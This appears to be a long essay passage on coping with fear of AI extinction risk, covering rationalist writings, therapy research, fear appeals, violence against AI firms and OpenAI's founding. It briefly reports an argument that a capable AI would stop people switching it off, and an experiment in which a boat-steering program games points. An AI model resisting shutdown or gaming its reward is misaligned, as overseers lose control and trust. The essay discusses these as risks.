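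Many readers took "Death with Dignity" as surrender. One said the goal felt the same as giving up and that they would not fight nearly as hard for it. The post brought another to tears. But a third said it made them realise they couldn't leave the problem to experts and convinced them to work on it themselves.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish kept Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a name for it that did not suggest resignation. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind works out what those draws are and prepares for them, without pretending that they are likely.

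Readers objected that nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive, while a card player knows what is in the deck. Someone who believes they have found the only way out may do something drastic and wreck better chances they never noticed. Another reader pictured a hundred people playing to their outs and working against one another. Ladish replied that he was more worried about people not trying to make good plans at all, and mentioned a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was a bad phrase for him, but much less sure that his own phrase would suit most people.

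### A mood that does not follow the state of the world

Nate Soares's essay "Detach the grim-o-meter" describes an inner gauge of how grim things are, with about seven settings, or perhaps twelve. A film detective searching for a kidnapped child can turn the gauge up as the case gets worse. But no twelve-point gauge can represent a world in which millions of people die of disease every year and the whole future is at risk. Anyone who tries will leave it at the top setting, where it can't show whether today is worse than yesterday. Soares advises people to keep the gauge but stop setting it by the state of the world.

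This may seem to break Yudkowsky's rule that calm, like fear, must fit the facts. Soares could answer that someone who enjoys a dinner with friends is responding to the dinner, not judging humanity's prospects. That answer works well for an evening off, but less well for an engineer deciding whether a new model is ready for release, because unease about the model might be the first sign that something is wrong with it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues thought that "detach the grim-o-meter" and the opposite advice, to feel emotions that match reality, could each help some people but could also be taken too far.

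Soares's image doesn't include a method for detaching the gauge. Greenberg suggests a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which people imagine a magic dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion, and decide where to set it. Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought their therapist wanted to turn the emotion down to zero, which seemed wrong to them. Rodriguez told Greenberg that constant fear still seemed to her proportionate to the truth, but when she imagined the dial, it was clear to her that she would turn it far down, though not to zero. The exercise can remove the suspicion that being calmer would be a betrayal, but it doesn't make anyone calmer by itself.

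Greenberg's advice about news is easier to follow. He suggests that people who need to keep up with AI pick a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He gets his own general news from a service that sends him one story a day. He guesses that at least 97% of stressful articles only remind people of dangers they already knew about. If that is right, someone who opens 20 such articles a day will learn of a new danger at most about four times a week, and will probably hear about the important ones from a trusted source anyway.

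Following alarming news can keep a fear going, though some people believe it toughens them because facing a fear usually weakens it. Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. He checks the weather obsessively before every trip and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe without the checking. Rodriguez pointed out that existential risks, unlike flying, really are dangerous. But following every update doesn't make anyone safer from AI, and people can find that out by leaving the news alone for a day.

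### A story about something else

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes how he copes, though he doubts that many people can do the same. He published it in December 2025 because Raymond Arnold, another member of the community, asked him to.

Yudkowsky, who writes fiction, thinks a character who goes mad because the world is ending is a cliché, and he refuses to be that character. He first made this kind of choice at about nine, when he decided that being a clever child would not turn him into Raistlin Majere, a bitter wizard in a series of fantasy novels.

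Yudkowsky also tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself. Long before ChatGPT, he met someone who believed they were about to build AGI and who, after talking to him, began to agonise over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought they had never come close to doing so, but his main objection was that they had found a new way to be the centre of the story. If they had almost destroyed the world, that would have mattered far more than their guilt.

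His remaining method is simply to decide to stay sane. He compares it to a trick he uses for getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement, treating it as a plan even though it feels like a prediction. In the same way, he refuses to rehearse the idea that he will fall apart when the news gets worse. He thinks people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural are making one more likely.

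Planning to stay calm comes close to believing something because it is useful, which Yudkowsky rejects. He accepts that people can sometimes stay calm by convincing themselves that they certainly will, but he calls this lying to yourself. One way to check that a plan has not become a false belief is to estimate the chance that it will fail. Someone can plan to stay calm, admit a one-in-five chance that they won't, and tell a friend what to do if that happens.

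Arnold said this kind of advice had helped him, because he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk and realised he could choose not to be. But another reader, who had no plans to go insane but was still "pretty anxious about everyone dying", found nothing in the post that helped. Yudkowsky says that his methods don't stop the pain of touching a hot stove, and that medication probably works better when the brain is short of some chemical. A third reader suspected that people don't normally go mad when they expect the world to end, since many who expect it soon carry on with their usual lives. If so, Yudkowsky might have stayed sane without his methods.

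Kaj Sotala objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. Someone who finds meaning in expecting to leave a mark on the world may not know how to live if the world is going to end. Yudkowsky replied with a base plan, "Stay still, die quietly". He said it was already better than going crazy, and that people could replace it as soon as they thought of something better. That is a fair reply to someone on the edge of panic, but it doesn't answer Sotala's question of how to find the better plan. Another commenter suggested that people could contribute to something larger than themselves now, since helping someone today is worth as much as helping someone after one's own death.

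Another reader argued that a sane person must keep learning from the world as well as avoid drama. Yudkowsky's post is scornful of journalists who ask how he is coping, and that scorn could make him miss one who has begun to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky replied that he treats journalists differently if they seem worried themselves.

### Motivation without guilt or fear

Greenberg borrows the term "dirty fuel" from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, for the harsh self-criticism that many high achievers use to motivate themselves. It often works for a while, which is why people are afraid to give it up, but it can cause a lot of suffering and end in burnout. One reason appears in Greenberg's survey of people working on global problems, where a respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough".

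Soares's essay series *Replacing Guilt* aims to help people motivate themselves with what they care about instead of with guilt. Richard Ngo's later "Replacing Fear" posts try to do the same for fear. Ngo thinks excitement about a goal is a better motive than fear of failing at it, and that people should find out what the frightened part of them wants instead of forcing it to obey.

People can change their motive for working on AI risk without changing their beliefs about AI. Either fear of dying or a fascination with deception could lead someone who puts the risk at 25% to study how AI models deceive people. Curiosity is probably easier to sustain for ten years than fear. But it can draw people away from useful problems towards more interesting ones, and some researchers seem to make AI more capable out of much the same curiosity.

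Greenberg doesn't think people can switch motives all at once, so he recommends small experiments on low-stakes tasks. Rodriguez gave the example of learning a subject because she fears people will judge her for not knowing it. Greenberg told her to ask whether she had any other reason to learn it. If the subject also interests her, she might choose a project she would enjoy, even if it isn't the quickest way to cover the material. If she finds no other reason, she has at least learned something about herself, and might drop the subject.

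### Making room for grief

Ruby, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), compares living with a high P(doom) to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness. He had hoped people would live for thousands of years, but now he has a baby daughter and does not know whether she will reach adolescence. He guesses the chance of things going well anyway is perhaps 3% or 5%.

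Ruby thinks the only honest ways to change a painful feeling are to make one's beliefs more accurate or to change the facts. He doesn't look for reasons to hope in order to feel better. He considers it dishonest to adopt a comforting falsehood, or to turn one's attention elsewhere in a way that makes one worse at dealing with the problem. When he can neither correct his beliefs nor change the facts, he lets the feeling stay. He has found that almost any emotion is bearable and that fighting it makes it worse. He still goes for exhilarating drives and plays with his daughter, though the thought of doom sometimes spoils these moments a little. The thought is more likely to fade for a while when he stops fighting it.

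So Ruby accepts his feelings but still wants to change the situation that causes them. Greenberg describes the same attitude in a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of survival if they do everything right. The patient can stop telling themselves that this can't be happening and still take every treatment. A patient who insists that everything will work out may skip treatments and may have to keep pushing the frightening thought away.

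Greenberg explains part of this with an example about money. Someone who drops from $10,000 to $7,000 because of a scam feels terrible, while someone who goes from $4,000 to $7,000 is delighted. People suffer longer if they keep comparing their situation with what they had before. One of Ruby's readers suggested an even lower point of comparison, arguing that extinction had always been the most likely result of technological progress and that the glorious future people now grieve for had only ever been a mirage. Ruby thought people's earlier hope had been justified, though not obviously so. The reader's idea may be comforting, but that is not a reason to believe it.

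Duncan Sabien's "A Way to Be Okay" suggests basing one's sense of being all right on how one acts instead of on whether humanity survives. This resembles changing the goal to dignity, but here people judge themselves by their own conduct. It helps only if they can meet the standard they set. Someone whose standard is to do everything possible to prevent extinction will fail every day and feel guilt instead of dread.

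Making room for painful thoughts can also turn into dwelling on them. Ruby believes nearly everyone gives the danger too little attention, and he chooses to risk giving it too much. One commenter thought the post sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, as if someone were going over the same doom in slightly different words, hoping it would finally feel different. For people who can think only about the danger, Ruby himself recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment in which people face whatever triggers their distress without carrying out the ritual that usually relieves it.

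One commenter suggested spending one to five minutes in private making the best case that P(doom) is close to zero, an exposure exercise that many rationalists would dislike. The exercise need not break any rule about truth, because people can rehearse an argument without accepting it. The commenter also kept a list of what mattered to them, with their job first, family second and doom third, and did not let doom move up.

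### Therapy when the illness is real

Ruby calls his approach his own version of several treatments, including acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT). In ACT, people practise noticing painful thoughts without fighting or obeying them, and then act on what they value. Researchers have tested ACT on people with good reason to be afraid.

*Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 randomised trials from six countries and found that the therapy reduced distress. The trials had only 711 participants in total, about 44 each. A trial with 22 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be large for a psychological treatment. When trials are this small, journals may also be more likely to publish the ones with lucky results, which makes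 a treatment look better than it is.

Fear that cancer will come back is closer to dread of AI, because the patient is afraid of something that may never happen. *Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* combined 23 controlled trials, 21 of them randomised. On average, treatment reduced the fear by 0.33 standard deviations, and by 0.28 at a later follow-up. A difference of 0.33 means that a treated patient chosen at random would be less afraid than one chosen from the comparison group about 59% of the time.

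The same analysis compared two families of cognitive behavioural therapy. Traditional therapies, which mainly aim to correct what people think, reduced the fear by 0.24. Contemporary ones, including ACT, which mainly aim to change how people respond to their thoughts, reduced it by 0.42. This supports Greenberg's doubts about weighing the evidence, although the traditional therapies also helped somewhat. The two families were tested in different trials, with different patients and therapists, so something other than the method could explain part of the gap.

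Patients may also improve because someone listens to them for an hour each week. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for adults with advanced cancer (CanACT)* describes a trial planned with this in mind, which would randomly assign 54 people with advanced cancer to up to eight sessions of either ACT or ordinary supportive talk. The main measure was how well people functioned in daily life three months later, which is a better test of ACT than whether they felt less sad. But the trial was meant to prepare for a larger one and was too small to settle the question.

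Nobody seems to have run a trial with people who fear AI, so it isn't clear how well these results apply to them. Someone who fears extinction has no equivalent of a cancer patient's doctors, scans and survival statistics, and can't expect their family to outlive them, as most patients can. But therapy helped even though many of the patients were in worse physical health than a typical LessWrong reader.

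The trials also measured distress but not whether patients still saw their illness accurately. Someone could become calmer by deciding that the cancer won't return. Researchers could check for this by asking patients to estimate their risk of recurrence before and after treatment and comparing the answers with their doctors' estimates. If patients' fear fell while their estimates stayed accurate, this would be good evidence that people can learn to be calm without denying the danger.

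### The promise that things will be fine

In December 2025, a LessWrong member published "Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse", an essay about being young when the world might soon end or change beyond recognition. It received more than 400 points. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, was worried about its young readers and responded with "You will be OK". He did not deny the risk, but he advised readers not to let dangers they couldn't influence consume them, and to concentrate on the possible futures in which their choices would matter.

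Barak's advice is sound and close to what Rodriguez does, but the title, "You will be OK", claims more than anyone can know. If P(doom) is 25%, it has at most a 75% chance of being true. A reader who puts P(doom) at 90% will think it is probably false, and may trust Barak less about everything else. Reassurance also tends to wear off. An anxious person feels better for an hour, reads another forecast and needs to hear it again.

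Readers of "Turning 20" offered comfort. One, a 21-year-old, said they had felt the distress it describes a year earlier but no longer did, after meditation, coaching and a lot of experimenting. They were now more ambitious and had better judgement than when they were in fight or flight. The essayist replied that they felt happy most days, though they grieved more than most people. They worried that a deep sense of being okay could turn into an unfounded belief that everything would be okay.

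Another reader, aged 24, had spent nearly a year burned out, crying at night as they imagined superintelligence taking everyone they loved. They now worked on AI safety, felt much calmer and still took the risk seriously. But they also comforted others by claiming that AI would leave everyone either dead or as rich as a trillionaire. That claim leaves out futures in which a few people use AI to seize power. Most of the safety leaders who met in February 2026 wanted more work on preventing this. The 24-year-old's recovery is encouraging whether or not the claim is true, but someone whose calm depends on the claim has a reason not to examine it.

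### Telling equanimity from avoidance

Two people may say they have made peace with the risk from AI when one has accepted it and the other has stopped thinking about it. They may feel much the same, so their actions are a more useful way to tell them apart.

Illness again provides a model. According to *Remote Psychological Interventions for Fear of Cancer Recurrence*, a low level of fear can help patients by encouraging them to attend check-ups, live more healthily and watch for symptoms. When the fear becomes distressing, some patients use health services too much, while others avoid the tests that would show whether the cancer had returned. A patient who goes to every scheduled scan and rarely thinks about cancer in between is doing better than either group.

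Similar signs are visible in people who think about AI:

| | Equanimity | Avoidance | Preoccupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about AI | Reads a few sources at set times | Skips anything about the danger | Checks all day |
| P(doom) | Gives a rough figure and says what would change it | Won't discuss it | Goes over it daily without new evidence |
| A serious incident | Gets upset, then reconsiders plans | Finds a quick reason why it doesn't count | Drops everything, then collapses |
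| Life outside AI | Enjoys it and can still talk about the risk | Enjoys it until someone mentions the risk | Feels guilty about it |

No single sign is enough to show that someone is denying the danger. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky had trouble sleeping while reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, at bedtime. He didn't suspect the book until his girlfriend suggested it might be the cause, and when he stopped reading it he slept well again. Another commenter asked whether he had then read it during the day, and he admitted he hadn't. That looks like avoidance, but he was still doing AI safety research and trying to share it quickly because he thought AGI might come soon. By Ruby's standard he had done nothing wrong, because putting the book down had not made him worse at dealing with the danger.

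Working on AI safety doesn't prove that someone has accepted the danger. Valentine was busy trying to save the world during the years when, by his own account, he was using fear to avoid an older pain. Someone who has left AI safety to teach chemistry may have fully accepted the danger and concluded that other people are better placed to reduce it. If she can explain that choice and say what would change her mind, she probably isn't avoiding the subject.

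Despair can be a form of avoidance too. Ruby noticed that he was tempted to raise his P(doom), because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and someone without hope has less to lose from bad news. A person who says calmly that everyone is going to die may have reached equanimity, or may only have escaped the uncertainty. Their response to good news can help show which. If a safety technique works better than expected, someone who has accepted the uncertainty should be willing to lower their estimate a little, even though renewed hope gives them something to lose.

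Before taking up one of these methods, a person can write down their P(doom) and their reasons for it. If they are calmer three months later and their estimate is lower, they should be able to explain why the estimate fell. They may have spotted a mistake they were too frightened to see before, which would be an improvement. If only their mood has changed, they should return to the old figure until they find a better reason to lower it.

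## How fear turns into action

Fear can affect what someone decides to do about AI risk even when it has not changed their P(doom). One way to look for its effect is to ask what a calm person with the same beliefs would have done.

### An alarm that its author withdrew

In April 2022, soon after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", another LessWrong member wrote a post calling on the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". After reading that week's AI papers, the member thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The member made the familiar argument that a capable AI would stop people from switching it off, asked readers not to build such systems, and offered $1,000 to anyone who raised an objection that nobody had yet refuted. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*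 quotes the post at length.

Other members pushed back, and the author withdrew the argument as "rash and ill-conceived". The author explained that the post was meant to express exasperation at the news, that it had no clearly defined goals, and that readers should probably change their view of the author's future opinions accordingly.

The forecast looks better now than the apology suggests. Three to seven years from April 2022 is 2025 to 2029, and the AI Futures Project's median date for an automated coder falls within that period. A calm person could have published the same forecast, but fear or exasperation seems to have made the author hasty, calling for an alarm before working out how people should respond. The mistake did little damage, since an author can retract a post.

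Among other things, Ruby advised frightened readers that month not to act rashly or unilaterally, and to be patient about helping. "Death with Dignity" had also urged people to keep their ethics. The warning against acting alone has a mathematical basis, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people could each do something drastic about AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If fear raises each person's chance of error to 15%, that rises to about 80%.

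Requiring the ten to agree first would almost eliminate this risk if their errors were independent, but it would help much less if they had all picked up the same fear from one another.

### Violence and threats

Prosecutors say that in April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of their executives. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. In June, police were investigating whether he had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

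His lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. If so, his views on AI may explain his alleged choice of target better than they explain why he became violent. But illness and belief can both contribute to the same act, and the court had not yet tested either side's account when it set a preliminary hearing for August.

Threats against AI companies have increased too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Not all come from people who fear extinction. One man, who had applied to Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for what he said was a theft.

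In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and had told the police about its concerns about him. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the violence.

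People can believe that AI will kill everyone and still condemn violence, though critics sometimes say otherwise. Someone with a P(doom) of 90% has a reason to attack a company only if they think an attack would lower the risk and see no other reason against it. An attack on one executive would not stop that company, let alone its competitors in the United States and China, and it would make peaceful campaigners easier to dismiss.

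Fear of AI is also far too common to explain these crimes by itself. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). The same share of all American adults would be nearly 200 million people.

### The Zizians

The group that outsiders call the Zizians formed on the edge of the rationalist community, around the blogger Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* lists six deaths that authorities have linked to its members. One member died in 2022 during an attack on a landlord in California. At the end of that year, someone shot and killed the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, at their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025 the landlord was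 murdered, and a few days later a border agent and another member died in a shootout in Vermont.

By February 2026 seven members were in jail awaiting trial. In June prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. She has denied any involvement, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted her as writing that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult". The woman accused of murdering the border agent has pleaded not guilty, and *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) reports that her lawyer disputes the official account. LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges but no murder charge in the reported cases. Her lawyers deny that she and her friends have formed a cult. In November she was preparing to represent herself in a federal gun case, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton,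 2026).

Sources also disagree about the members' motives. *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) gives the group a single mission, stopping AI. WHYY describes a mixture of radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. The deaths fit WHYY's description better, since killing a landlord, a couple at home or a border agent would do nothing to slow AI.

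In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to a different belief, an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) that required them always to escalate when someone threatened them. Brennan is a rationalist who interviewed ten people associated with several troubled groups around the community. The Zizians had argued for this theory long before anyone was hurt. Isolation probably made it more convincing, and trying to put half the brain to sleep probably made them reason worse.

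Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because it has no former members to ask, so Brennan is too confident in calling the evidence about decision theory unequivocal. However, the man accused of murdering the landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota apart from reading her blog, which does support the emphasis on belief over group pressure.

Fear of AI may do more to explain how people come to join such groups. Someone who expects extinction within a few years may see little point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, but may lack the skills for a job in AI safety. Brennan says these people attach themselves to any project that might help, and the unlucky ones end up in an abusive group. Salamon has said the idea that AI will either solve everything or kill everyone is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Distrust of experts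 can make this worse. Jessica Taylor, who knew some of the Zizians, told Brennan that people who reject the usual authorities may still let someone else do their thinking.

The same beliefs can also do people good. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. On tired mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned, got a job and became less depressed. Brennan found that groups did better when they worked on something outside themselves, such as software or a building, than when they spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's motives. The pattern comes from a handful of groups, but it suggests that someone frightened about AI should be careful about whom they live with.

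Other rationalists had noticed the danger. The journalist Max Read noted that LaSota's influence had inspired several websites and posts warning people about her.

### The fear that someone else will build it first

Fear of AI may have had its largest effect through people who responded by building it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funding. DeepMind's founders had met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Altman enjoys teasing Yudkowsky, so his tweet alone isn't strong evidence. But Musk later sued OpenAI, and emails released in court or published by the company in its defence show what the founders said to one another at the time.

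In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he proposed that the new laboratory aim to create the first general AI, use it to empower individuals, and make safety "a first-class requirement".

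OpenAI used gentler language in its public announcement that December, saying it would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, free from the need to make money for investors.

Musk's fear is easier to see. In February 2016, while urging his colleagues to offer researchers more money, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, reminded him that they all wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They were objecting to a plan that could have given Musk that kind of control.

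Fear of a rival was therefore one of the founders' reasons, though they had others. Some wanted to do ambitious research. In a private note from 2017, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI says Musk's side took such notes out of context.

A calm person could have written Altman's email. Starting another laboratory seems sensible if nobody can stop AI, Google will probably build it first, and a different builder would be safer. But the email leaves out how a new competitor would affect the others. Suppose that, ignoring any effect of the race, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if Google builds AGI first and 10% if the new laboratory does. If each is equally likely to win, adding the new laboratory lowers the average risk from 20% to 15%. If the race makes both of them careless enough to add more than five percentage points, the founders have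 increased the risk.

No one can measure those five points, but the competition was real. In late 2022, after ChatGPT's success, Google's managers declared a "code red". Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety, among other things, had already founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new laboratory made it more likely that AI development would go ahead whatever any one of them did, as Altman had assumed from the start. But Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu all had large AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, so there would probably have been some race without it.

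Fear also made OpenAI plan to be less open. In January 2016 the founders discussed an essay in which Scott Alexander argued that publishing everything could help a careless group build a dangerous AI. Musk agreed with Sutskever's reply that it would make sense to share less as AGI came closer, and that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit.

In experiments, fearful people tend to prefer the safer gamble, but OpenAI's founders had no obviously safe option because they saw leaving AGI to Google as a gamble too. Musk's stress may have made him spend more and move faster. But the decision to compete was based mainly on the belief that nobody could stop AI, which deserved more scrutiny than it seems to have received.

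### Whether frightening people works

Campaigners who want governments to slow AI down need public support, and many seek it by describing how everyone might die. Psychologists call this a fear appeal.

In a small 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening version made students more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated, but not more likely to do it. Some students also received planning instructions, which included a map showing the campus health centre and a request to work out when they could go. About 28% of those who received both a booklet and the instructions got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet. None of the students who received the instructions without a booklet about the danger got vaccinated.

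The largest summary of later research, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, appeared in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2015. It combined 248 samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something that would help, and 0.21 when it did not.

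Suppose 30% of people would write to a politician about some danger without prompting. If these averages applied to letter writing, and the urge to write followed a bell curve, a frightening message would raise that share to about 38%, and one that also explained what to do would raise it to about 46%.

Tannenbaum's team found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, and found that they worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they must keep doing. But the figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come mostly from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and then measured what people did. In those few experiments, a more threatening message changed behaviour, by 0.31 standard deviations, only when people felt able to respond. In 2018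 several of the same researchers argued that health campaigns put far too much faith in fear.

Both groups think it helps to tell people what they can do. They disagree about whether fear without such advice does a little good or none.

The usual explanation is that people who hear about a danger try to reduce it if they think they can. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. Few people have an obvious step to take about AI, so a warning may lead many people to try to reduce their fear instead.

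Rationalists have a further reason to be careful with fear appeals. In a 2017 essay, Scott Alexander distinguished methods of persuasion that work better for people who are right from methods that work for anyone. Fear appeals belong largely to the second group, since a vivid account of a false danger can frighten people as much as an account of a real one. Campaigners who use fear should therefore also give their audience an argument that would fail if the danger were not real.

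### Jack Clark's fear and David Sacks's complaint

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", based on a talk he gave in Berkeley. He recalled lying in bed as a child, afraid of shapes in the dark that turned out to be clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find a real creature. He was optimistic that the technology would keep improving quickly and said he was "deeply afraid" of where that might lead. One reason was an old OpenAI experiment in which a program steering a boat kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

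Clark suggested that AI companies listen to people's worries and that the public demand companies share what they know about matters such as jobs and mental health. The research recommends giving people an action they can take and a reason to think it will work. Anyone can make Clark's demand, but he said much less about why it would work, and better data on jobs would not keep a very capable AI under control.

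David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company gets rules written for its own benefit. He also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, and that the California safety law it had backed applied in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers the complaint about start-ups well, but it doesn't rule out an advantage over larger rivals. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had commercial interests of his own in the industry. The dispute has no bearing on whether Clark's boat is a good guide to how more powerful systems behave.

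Perkins, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, made a more useful criticism, writing that frightening messages about AI seem "absolutely insane" to people who do not already have a high P(doom), and that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes". Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* had actually called for an international ban on large training runs, which governments should be willing to enforce with airstrikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Perkins's mistake shows how a drastic remedy can distract readers from the danger it is meant to prevent. Average results can hide reactions like this one, because a message can move most of its audience slightly and still put some people off completely.

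The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Nobody can say how much of this concern is due to warnings about extinction, since people also worry about their jobs, their children and AI's effect on the news. Rationalists' warnings, AI companies' statements and the technology's progress also all reached the public at about the same time.

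Worried people have acted most visibly against local data centres. In November 2026, American voters went against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These worries are ordinary compared with extinction, but people could vote on them and had a clear idea of what their vote would do.
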